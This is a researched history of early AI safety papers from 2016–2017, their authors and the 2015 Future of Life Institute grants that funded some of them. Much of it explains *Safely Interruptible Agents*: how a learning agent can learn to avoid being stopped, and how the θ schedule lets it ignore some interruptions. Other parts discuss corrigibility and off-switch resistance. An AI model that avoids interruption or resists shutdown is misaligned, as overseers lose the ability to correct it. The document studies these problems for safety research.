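# Who wrote and paid for the first AI safety papers at mainstream AI conferences, 2016–2017

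## The papers, the conferences and the institutions

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm that its makers did not intend. Part of the field deals with long-term risk: the possibility that much more capable systems will one day pursue goals nobody wanted and resist attempts to correct them. Until the middle of the 2010s, most writing on that subject came out as books, institute reports and papers at small specialised meetings. In 2016 and 2017 a few papers with this motivation passed peer review at the big general conferences, where AI researchers publish their main results. Five stand out:

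- At the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in New York in June 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out how people could repeatedly stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped. MIRI (2016) described the paper as a collaboration between Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who belonged to both the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
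- At the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS) in Barcelona in December 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a robot that has to find out what its human partner wants. All four authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley.
- At the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2017, the same four published a paper they had posted as a preprint the year before. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a robot would let a person turn it off.
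- At NIPS in Long Beach in December 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the goal its designer wrote down as a clue to what the designer meant.
- At the same meeting, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Two of the six authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation and three gave DeepMind; the sixth, Tom Brown, gave none.

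### Reward

All five papers turn on reward, a term from reinforcement learning. In that method a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. Orseau and Armstrong write the agent's goal at time t as maximising the expected value of

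r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where the discount γ is a fixed number, at least 0 and less than 1.

The agent receives only a numerical reward and has no access to what its designer had in mind, and designers often choose the reward badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

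Even a well-chosen reward can lead to unwanted behavior when people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns 0. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors although nobody wanted that. The long-term worry is that a capable agent will have a reason to stop people from switching it off if it expects to lose reward when they do.

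### What counts as first

A conference's main track consists of the papers that go through full peer review and into the proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, usually with lighter review. The count of five includes only papers that appeared in the main track of a general AI conference and whose authors themselves gave the risk from advanced or misaligned AI as a reason for the work. It therefore leaves out specialised conferences, such as the one on artificial general intelligence where Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves.

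Four of the papers easily meet the second condition. Orseau and Armstrong mention fears that a "superintelligent" agent may resist shutdown, and Christiano and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on the gap between human values and what machines optimise. *Inverse Reward Design* may not meet it. Its examples are a robot driving into lava and a boat in a racing game circling for points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect these to the longer term mainly through "value alignment", the problem of giving machines the goals people actually have.

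The list of papers depends on how AI safety is defined. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) appeared in the main track of the AAAI conference (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) in February 2016, four months before the UAI paper. It presents a method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, allowing for false beliefs and temptation. For example, a person who walks past a donut shop and gives in may still have preferred the vegetarian café. The paper acknowledges funding from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and its subject is clearly close to value alignment. But Evans and colleagues motivate the work with questions such as which posts or photos to show a user, not with AI risk.

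UAI 2016 also accepted a paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, all from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or MIRI. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* describes it as the solution to an old open problem in game theory. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, counted it as a safety paper in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016), along with a NIPS main-track paper from ETH Zurich on robots that explore without getting into situations they cannot reverse.

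The definition of an AI safety paper affects any conclusion about institutions. Including the AAAI paper and the game theory paper adds more people from the same small circle around Oxford and MIRI, but authors from well outside it also come in if the definition covers everything that a sympathetic reader found relevant.

### How a general conference chooses its papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which decide on all their papers within a few months. NIPS 2016 is unusually well documented because its organisers analysed their own data. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,425 submissions and 568 acceptances, an acceptance rate of 23 percent.

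Authors submitted their papers by the end of May. Software then helped match the papers to referees and to 100 area chairs, senior researchers who typically handled 20 to 30 papers each. It scored every possible pairing as b × (a + s), where a measures how well the paper's content fits the referee's academic profile, s measures how far the subject areas chosen by the authors and the referee overlap, and b, between 0.25 and 1, depends on whether the referee had asked for the paper or asked to avoid it. For each paper, the area chair picked one senior referee by hand. The software added two more referees from a pool of invited researchers and three from a pool of volunteers, whom the organisers had recruited from the people who had submitted papers. About 70 percent of the volunteers were doctoral students.

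Referees scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, originality, potential impact and clarity; a 3 meant good enough for a poster. The authors could then reply to the reviews in writing, though Shah and colleagues found that scores changed little afterwards. The referees and area chair discussed the paper, and area chairs made the decisions in pairs, taking difficult cases to the two programme chairs. Authors' names were hidden from referees but not from area chairs. Forty-five of the accepted papers were given talks; *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) was given one the following year. UAI and IJCAI used broadly the same process, with their own rules.

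A main-track paper counts in hiring and promotion roughly as a good journal article does in other sciences, so a doctoral student could hardly build a career in machine learning on a subject these conferences would not accept. Acceptance also mattered for long-term safety because the subject's respectability was in doubt. In *Transcript*, a podcast for FLI, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". When Armstrong's paper got into UAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) pointed out that the conference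 was among the most prestigious in machine learning. These remarks all come from people who wanted safety research to succeed, so they are good evidence that its supporters cared about acceptance, but much weaker evidence that acceptance changed any sceptic's mind.

### The workshop route

Earlier work on long-term safety had usually reached general conferences through workshops. One of these, on AI and ethics, took place in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015 at that year's AAAI conference. The conference had 16 workshops, according to Malitsky, Marcus and colleagues (2015), in *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series*. A speaker's account, the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), describes the other topics discussed there. Nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the example of a runaway train that a bystander can divert from five people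 towards one. Other speakers asked whether a computer may lie to persuade someone, or when a home-care system should report a patient who skips medication.

One of these papers was "Corrigibility", by three MIRI researchers and Armstrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. The Liverpool speaker mentioned the topic only in a parenthesis. The workshop's papers appeared in a separate technical report, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2015), not in the main proceedings, for which the conference had selected 539 of 1,991 submissions.

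Later papers referred back to the workshop. Orseau and Armstrong cite "Corrigibility" and a second workshop paper by Armstrong as earlier attempts on their own problem, and the Berkeley group compares *The Off-Switch Game* with the "shutdown problem" from "Corrigibility". Conn (2016) reported in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* that AAAI hosted another workshop in February 2016, this time with "safety" in its name and with FLI taking part. Safety papers kept appearing at workshops even after main tracks began accepting them. Four of the six NIPS 2016 papers that Krakovna listed as relevant to long-term safety appeared at workshops.

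### The institutions

DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of the company's research groups, to form Google DeepMind, which now builds Google's Gemini models.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. It later made ChatGPT. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

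The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including AI. The university closed it in April 2024.

MIRI is an independent nonprofit in Berkeley and has never been part of the university there. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of the 2010s its staff worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. It has since turned mainly to public argument and policy, and calls for a halt to developing superintelligent AI.

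The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched it in August 2016 with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which CHAI (2016) put at $5,555,550 over five years. CHAI's announcement of the 2017 NIPS paper, *CHAI and OpenAI Work Together on Inverse Reward Design* (2017), lists Russell and Anca Dragan as the centre's principal investigators.

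FLI is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014. It ran the 2015 grant competition that supported several of the authors. It now works largely on policy and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to its website. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker that advised mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

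### What an acknowledgement can prove

In most papers, the authors thank their supporters near the end. A funder named there almost certainly supported at least one author before the final version, because authors have little reason to invent a backer and many grants require a credit. But the acknowledgment does not include an amount, and it usually does not specify which part of the work the money covered. It also cannot show whether the authors would have written the same paper without the money.

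A version of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* dated February 2024 thanks CHAI, FLI, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and the US defence research agency DARPA. CHAI announced its launch grant on 29 August 2016, but NIPS submissions had closed at the end of May, so the grant can hardly have paid for the research the referees judged. It may have supported the authors while they prepared the final text, or they may have credited the centre because they had joined it by then.

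A paper that names no grant is just as hard to interpret. Orseau and Armstrong thank Alexander Tamas, an investor, and "many people at FHI, MIRI and Google DeepMind". Their acknowledgement does not connect Tamas with money, but the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement does, by giving Armstrong's post as Alexander Tamas Fellow. Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for "a supportive research environment" and name no grant either, since a company laboratory pays its researchers' salaries and computing bills itself. A count of named funders alone would suggest that the Berkeley papers had many backers and the laboratory paper had none. For universities, funders' grant pages supply some of the missing information, often including the amount, date and recipient. The two laboratories published no such figures for individual papers.

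## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

FLI published the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant from its 2015 competition. Each of the five papers has an author who held one of these grants or worked at an institute that held one. The dates and the second funder's own account of the round make it less clear that the money produced the papers, though this overlap looks like strong evidence that it did.

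### From Puerto Rico to the call for proposals

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". About 80 people seem to have attended, since FLI's *2016 Annual Report* describes a later meeting of about 160 people as twice the size. An open letter followed, calling for research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they reliably do what people want. Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy staff who attended the conference recalled it in *Future of Life Institute General Support*, a write-up of a later and smaller grant. They said it drew prominent people with no earlier record of interest in AI safety, many of whom seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards.

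Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was one of the participants, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015), which he advised. On 15 January he promised FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. The press release, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), gives the researchers' earlier open letter as the reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

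FLI opened the competition a week later, on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in two categories. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay for a small team for up to three years, and centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would set up a research centre on AI policy. The grants were for universities and other nonprofits; an applicant at a company needed an outside organisation to administer the grant. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

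Proposals had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far exceeded its current abilities, but applicants could propose a near-term problem if solving it looked like a first step. This made it fairly easy for an ordinary machine learning researcher to apply. FLI also wanted to "complement, not supplement" conventional funding. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, the defence agency DARPA or a company's research budget, and vice versa.

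### Two rounds of review

Applicants had a little over five weeks, until 1 March, to send a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a rough budget and a CV. They did not need to have published on the subject before, because FLI hoped to attract newcomers. Nearly 300 applied.

A panel screened these short proposals and invited some applicants to submit full ones by 17 May. A full proposal could be up to 15 pages long, or 20 for a centre, and included a detailed budget, a list of the team's other funding and three suggested referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a second panel met in late June to decide the ranking and budgets. The criteria included scientific merit, the chance of success, the applicants' qualifications and value for money.

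On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) scheduled the payments and the start of work for 1 September. One-year grants were to end in August 2016 and longer ones in August 2018. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money and made the grants from a fund that FLI advised.

### The sums

Musk's contribution to this round had a ceiling of $6 million from the start. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that created Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, published Open Philanthropy's assessment of the round, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It explains that FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants asked for about the same amount every year, so any project shorter than three years left a gap. If $300,000 of the first year's $2 million went to one-year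 projects, $300,000 of the second year's money would go unspent.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start because it was considering adding money. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser. Amodei later co-authored the 2017 paper on human preferences and now heads Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After its representatives attended the June panel meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel had put in its strongest group. Musk's condition that money be spent evenly did not apply to this grant, so it could also cover shorter projects. Open Philanthropy suggested that some applicants spread one- or two-year budgets over a longer period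 to meet Musk's condition, and many did. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records the award in August 2015.

The two contributions total $7,186,000, which fits the "about $7 million" in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and the $7.1 million in its 2016 report. The $11 million in the title is Musk's full $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's grant. FLI meant to keep the other $4 million of Musk's money for later rounds.

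FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now puts the round at $6.5 million, down from about $7.2 million in 2015, still for 37 recipients, and does not explain the change. One likely reason is that the 2015 figures were plans. In Tegmark (2015), *And the winners are…*, FLI's president wrote that the teams had been "recommended for funding", and FLI still had to check each grant. Some teams may have received less than the recommended amount or returned unspent money. The lower figure may also leave out four grants for conferences and education, but those came to $448,807, and subtracting them still leaves over $6.7 million. Neither explanation is certain, but FLI probably paid out somewhat less than the $7.2 million it recommended.

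Some of the money may also have arrived later than planned. The timetable had set payment for September 2015, but FLI spent $2.6 million in 2016, 84 percent of it on research grants, and described most of those grant payments as first instalments.

### The awards behind the papers

Five of the 37 awards relate directly to the early conference papers. They total about $2.37 million, a third of the round's funding, and most of it went to the Oxford–Cambridge centre.

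| Recipient | Institution | Amount recommended | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | $342,727 | Aligning a machine's values with people's |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Theory of aligning superintelligent systems |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | $227,212 | Learning preferences from imperfect human choices |
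| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | $50,000 | Human oversight of autonomous systems |

Russell's proposal to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) closely matches the Berkeley group's NIPS 2016 paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The abstract in FLI's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* proposes "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), one of FLI's published profiles of its grantees, lists the paper among the results. Full proposals were due a year before the NIPS deadline, so the grant could well have paid for part of the work. But Russell had the central idea before the grant began, because he asked FLI to fund it.

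The link between the Oxford–Cambridge centre and *Safely Interruptible Agents* is looser. Bostrom proposed a centre to develop policies for governments and industry, while the paper is mathematical and has little to do with policy. FLI's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) nevertheless lists it among the centre's publications, next to Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development and a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb. When the grant was announced, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described its purpose as "policy and technical research", which would cover such a paper. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, but the paper names no grant. FLI's list is therefore the main evidence that its money supported the paper, and FLI had an interest in claiming a result that, by its own account, had attracted hundreds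 of news articles.

Evans's paper on inferring preferences from people who are misinformed or easily tempted acknowledges FLI, but Evans and his co-authors must have done much of the research before the grant period began on 1 September 2015. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) dates the paper's acceptance by the AAAI conference to that autumn. FLI also credits the grant with a 2015 NIPS workshop paper that added short-sighted and procrastinating agents to the same method. It credits the grant, too, with an online textbook that Evans began in spring 2016 to explain the approach to readers without a background in AI.

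Fallenstein's project at MIRI had the most openly long-term subject of the five. The proposal discussed "superintelligent" systems and planned to improve simple mathematical models of corrigible agents. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) credits the project with the game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein at UAI 2016, in which players must learn how their opponents behave. They can learn this only if each player starts by giving some probability to what the others will actually do, which is hard to arrange when they are all reasoning about each other. Leike and colleagues built a class of players that meets this condition and showed that they can come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The profile also credits the project with a MIRI working paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, and presents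 it as one of MIRI's most important results to date.

Christiano received the smallest of the five grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a system that acts as a human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved, so people don't have to supervise each decision. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences has a similar theme, but it credits the two laboratories and no grant, and the institute's publication list for 2016 has nothing under Christiano's name.

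FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole programme by the end of 2016, although its list includes working papers and technical reports. At least eight papers on the list appeared in the main tracks of NIPS, UAI and IJCAI that year, including *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the game theory paper by Leike and colleagues. Some of the others concern faster planning, robots that describe their routes, or ways of estimating a model's error without labelled data, and a paper at another large conference analyses hash functions. In its annual report, FLI explains how each of these might help with safety, for example by making a system easier to verify. Researchers could have published most of them without mentioning long-term risk, so an FLI grant clearly did not require academics to change subject.

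### What Open Philanthropy thought of the round

Open Philanthropy valued the competition for more than the research it would fund, calling it the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Its staff thought that good applicants who were rejected and felt they had wasted their time might avoid the subject afterwards. They also thought the field was too young to know which approaches would prove important, and hoped that researchers from different backgrounds would try different ones. They were mostly pleased with the applications and with the panel, which they thought had favoured neither the established academics nor the existing safety community.

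Their criticisms mostly concern how the competition treated academics. FLI capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15 percent. Overheads on American federal grants are usually much higher. As FLI pointed out, a low cap leaves more money for research, but the university has to agree to it, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate.

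FLI also pressed finalists to ask for less. In an email quoted by GiveWell, it predicted "a much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant improvement at $100,000. Open Philanthropy summarized the advice as saying that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Russell, Evans and Fallenstein all won more than twice that amount, so the advice was not a strict limit. But a leading laboratory had only the email to guide it when deciding whether to write a 15-page proposal.

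Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because of the pressure on budgets, but they stayed in. Others did withdraw between the rounds, including some with what Open Philanthropy considered strong proposals from leading institutions. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed to these withdrawals. It thought the same pressure might partly explain why fewer winning projects involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than it would have liked. Both explanations are guesses, because it never spoke to the people who withdrew. The shortage of deep learning projects matters for the later papers because deep learning was already the most active part of AI research, and the only one of the five papers that relied on it came from two company laboratories.

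The assessment is limited as evidence because Open Philanthropy was judging a round it had helped pay for, FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and GiveWell disclosed personal ties between its staff and several applicants. It is still fairly candid. Staff complained, for instance, that FLI's early estimate had led them to expect more very strong proposals than they found. A year later, in the write-up of the smaller grant, Open Philanthropy recalled an "unexpectedly high number of strong proposals" and left out the disappointment. Both statements can be true if staff had expected few strong proposals at the outset and FLI's estimate then raised their expectations too far.

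### Did the round create the field?

FLI calls the competition the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety and says it helped the subject "go mainstream". It would be hard to argue that the competition started AI safety research, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already worked on these problems for years. "Corrigibility" appeared at a workshop on 25 January 2015, three days after FLI opened the competition and more than seven months before the first grants were due to start.

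A more serious possibility is that the round paid for research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Open Philanthropy thought it "relatively likely" that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but said this was far from clear for the majority. It was not very concerned either way, because a successful competition would encourage the field whatever happened to individual projects. Its view is hard to reconcile with FLI's rule that grants should go to work that conventional funders would not support. Judging by the publication list, FLI applied that rule loosely.

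The best-known recipients had other sources of funding. In December 2015, five months after FLI's announcement, the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a ten-year centre on the future of AI, with Bostrom as the lead at Oxford and Russell as the lead at Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh's notice put the sum at just over $15 million, about twice the whole FLI round. Leverhulme might not have paid for the particular papers, and the FLI grants may have made both men's groups more attractive to the next funder. Still, it is difficult to believe that Russell's research on value alignment depended on $342,727 from FLI. The grants are more likely to have made a real difference for people earlier in their careers or outside the universities, such as Evans and Fallenstein, though MIRI had private donors too.

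The competition may have done more for the subject's standing. Its winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, and Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI. Dietterich's presidential address at the AAAI conference in February 2016 was titled "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence". A doctoral student could now point to some of the field's most senior people who had taken money to work on AI safety, which was harder in 2014. The grants don't fully explain that change either, because prominent people had signed the open letter before there was any money to apply for.

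## DeepMind and Oxford: "Safely Interruptible Agents"

*Safely Interruptible Agents* was the first of the five papers to reach a main track, and probably one of the cheapest. It has two authors and consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiments, so it can't have cost much beyond two people's time. Google paid one author through DeepMind, and the other held an Oxford fellowship founded by a technology investor.

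### The two authors

Laurent Orseau's field was the mathematics of universal agents, idealised programs that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. "Safely Interruptible Agents" cites two of his earlier papers. One, written with Mark Ring, is about how an agent that looks for shortcuts to reward can defeat any reward function. The other, from 2013, proves that AIXI, the best-known universal agent, can fall short of optimal behaviour however long it runs. MIRI's researchers already knew Orseau's work. When MIRI announced the new paper, it recommended an earlier piece by Orseau and Ring on agents that are part of the world they act in, and a paper on the same theme by two of its own staff.

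Stuart Armstrong came from AI safety research. FHI hired him and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute by one of its members (Sandberg, 2024). Armstrong had written a popular introduction to AI risk, *Smarter Than Us*, and had worked on making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals. He was also a research associate at MIRI.

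Neither Oxford's announcement nor MIRI's explains how the two men came to work together, but their employers had been in contact for years. Sandberg recalls that Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, when DeepMind was newly founded. Nick Bostrom gave a talk at DeepMind in September 2014, according to *AI*, a case study the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's 2021 assessment of university research. Both events came before the 2015 grants, so the two sides didn't need a funder to introduce them.

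### From changing goals to changing behaviour

Armstrong had first tried to solve the problem in "Utility indifference", a paper for the January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Suppose an agent expects to lose half a point of reward when someone stops it. Armstrong proposed giving the agent that half point automatically, so that it gains nothing by avoiding the interruption. In "Corrigibility", at the same workshop, he and three MIRI researchers used the idea to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals.

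In the UAI paper, an interruption temporarily changes the agent's behaviour without changing its goals or rewards. To the agent, the change looks like its own decision. MIRI describes the two approaches as covering different parts of corrigibility. The older one makes the agent indifferent to programmers changing its goals, while the newer one makes it indifferent to them changing its everyday behaviour.

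In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption with three ingredients. A function I, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy specifies what the agent does then, such as stepping back or standing still. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect. The probability of each action is then

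θI × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

θ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. "Safely Interruptible Agents" includes a remark to make this clear, because θ is easy to misread as the chance that somebody presses it.

### What counts as safe

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show why the obvious aim, an agent that earns as much as it can while accounting for the chance that people will interrupt it, is wrong. The example uses a discount of 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before.

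The agent starts in state 1. It can take action b, which pays 0.9 and leaves it where it is, or action a, which pays 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a pays 1 again, but this is also where people interrupt, and an interruption forces the agent to take an action that pays nothing. If nobody interrupts, always choosing a is best:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

If interruptions take effect in state 2 at least half the time, the first step still gives a reward of 1, but the second gives 1 at most half the time. The second step's reward is also discounted by half, so it adds at most 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, even if the agent is never interrupted again, so the total is at most 1.75. An agent that stays in state 1 and keeps taking b gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

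An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore stay in state 1 permanently. Nobody interrupts it there, but it gets 1.8 instead of the 2 it could have had without interruptions. The warehouse robot stayed indoors for the same reason. The agent has learned to avoid the place where people can stop it, without disabling a button or deceiving anyone.

The paper's definition of safe interruptibility rules this out. It considers, at any point in the agent's history, the gap between the most the agent could earn from then on if nobody interrupted it again and what its own policy would earn on the same assumption. The agent is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero over time, whatever the interruptions are, while θ rises towards 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. In the example the gap stays at 0.2 forever, so the agent that takes interruptions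 into account fails even the weaker test.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, written Q, of how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. After every step they move the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards a target. The targets differ in one term:

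- Q-learning: reward + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions available next)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next)

When someone forces the agent to take an unprofitable action in state 2, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate of the value of going there. After enough interruptions, the agent prefers state 1. Q-learning instead uses the best action available, even if the agent didn't take it. It values going to state 2 at 2 and delaying by one step at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent still goes, however often people interrupt it.

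A small change fixes Sarsa. The modified version uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, roughly what the agent would have done if left alone, instead of the action it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that, like Q-learning, it passes the stronger test.

Both proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The last condition is the reason for θ. If interruptions always worked, the agent might never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it, so it has to ignore some of them, but fewer over time. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is a constant above 0 and at most 1. With c = 1, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring an interruption on its hundredth visit and a 1% chance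 on its ten-thousandth. A designer can make these chances much smaller by lowering c, but cannot make them zero. This is an awkward property for an emergency stop, and most of the press coverage missed it.

### The universal agent

The last part of the paper offers a counterexample to the long-term worry about agents that resist shutdown. The counterexample needed an ideal agent that eventually behaves optimally, and Orseau had shown in 2013 that AIXI does not. The paper instead uses an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter designed in 2011. This agent goes through a list of possible worlds, acts as if it is in the first one consistent with everything it has seen so far, and occasionally acts at random for a while in case that world is the wrong one.

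The original agent explored so rarely that θ could have risen only at a rate the authors call "unsatisfyingly slow". They made it explore more often, corrected a minor mistake in one of the older lemmas, and proved that the modified agent passes the weaker test with θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t counts the agent's steps. θ still rises slowly with this change, and after a million steps the agent would ignore about 7 percent of interruptions.

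The proof works as a counterexample because it describes a very capable learner that does not gain an incentive to resist when it is interrupted. It is less reassuring about real systems. No computer could run this agent, and the proof covers only worlds without chance events. The interruption mechanism is also built into the agent, so the proof does not cover an agent that could alter its own program or build another one without the mechanism. The authors were also unsure whether their approach would work for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of actions. They did not address interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two every morning. They thought these might need "a completely different solution", because the agent should plan ahead and leave its work in good order.

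Orseau and Armstrong didn't record who did which part. The problem comes from Armstrong's workshop papers and the last section from Orseau's speciality, but this doesn't establish that Armstrong supplied the problem and Orseau the proofs. In the announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Orseau called Armstrong's technical skills, as well as his creativity, essential to the work.

### Getting into UAI

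Seventeen months passed between the workshop and the conference. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety", and that FHI's researchers began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly in response. "Safely Interruptible Agents" fits that strategy. Its subject was still an agent that learns to avoid being stopped, but the two main examples were now textbook algorithms, and the central results were theorems that a referee could check whatever they thought about superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" appears in one short paragraph of the introduction. Only four of the 20 works in the bibliography deal directly with controlling advanced AI: the two workshop papers, Bostrom's book and Omohundro's 2008 paper.

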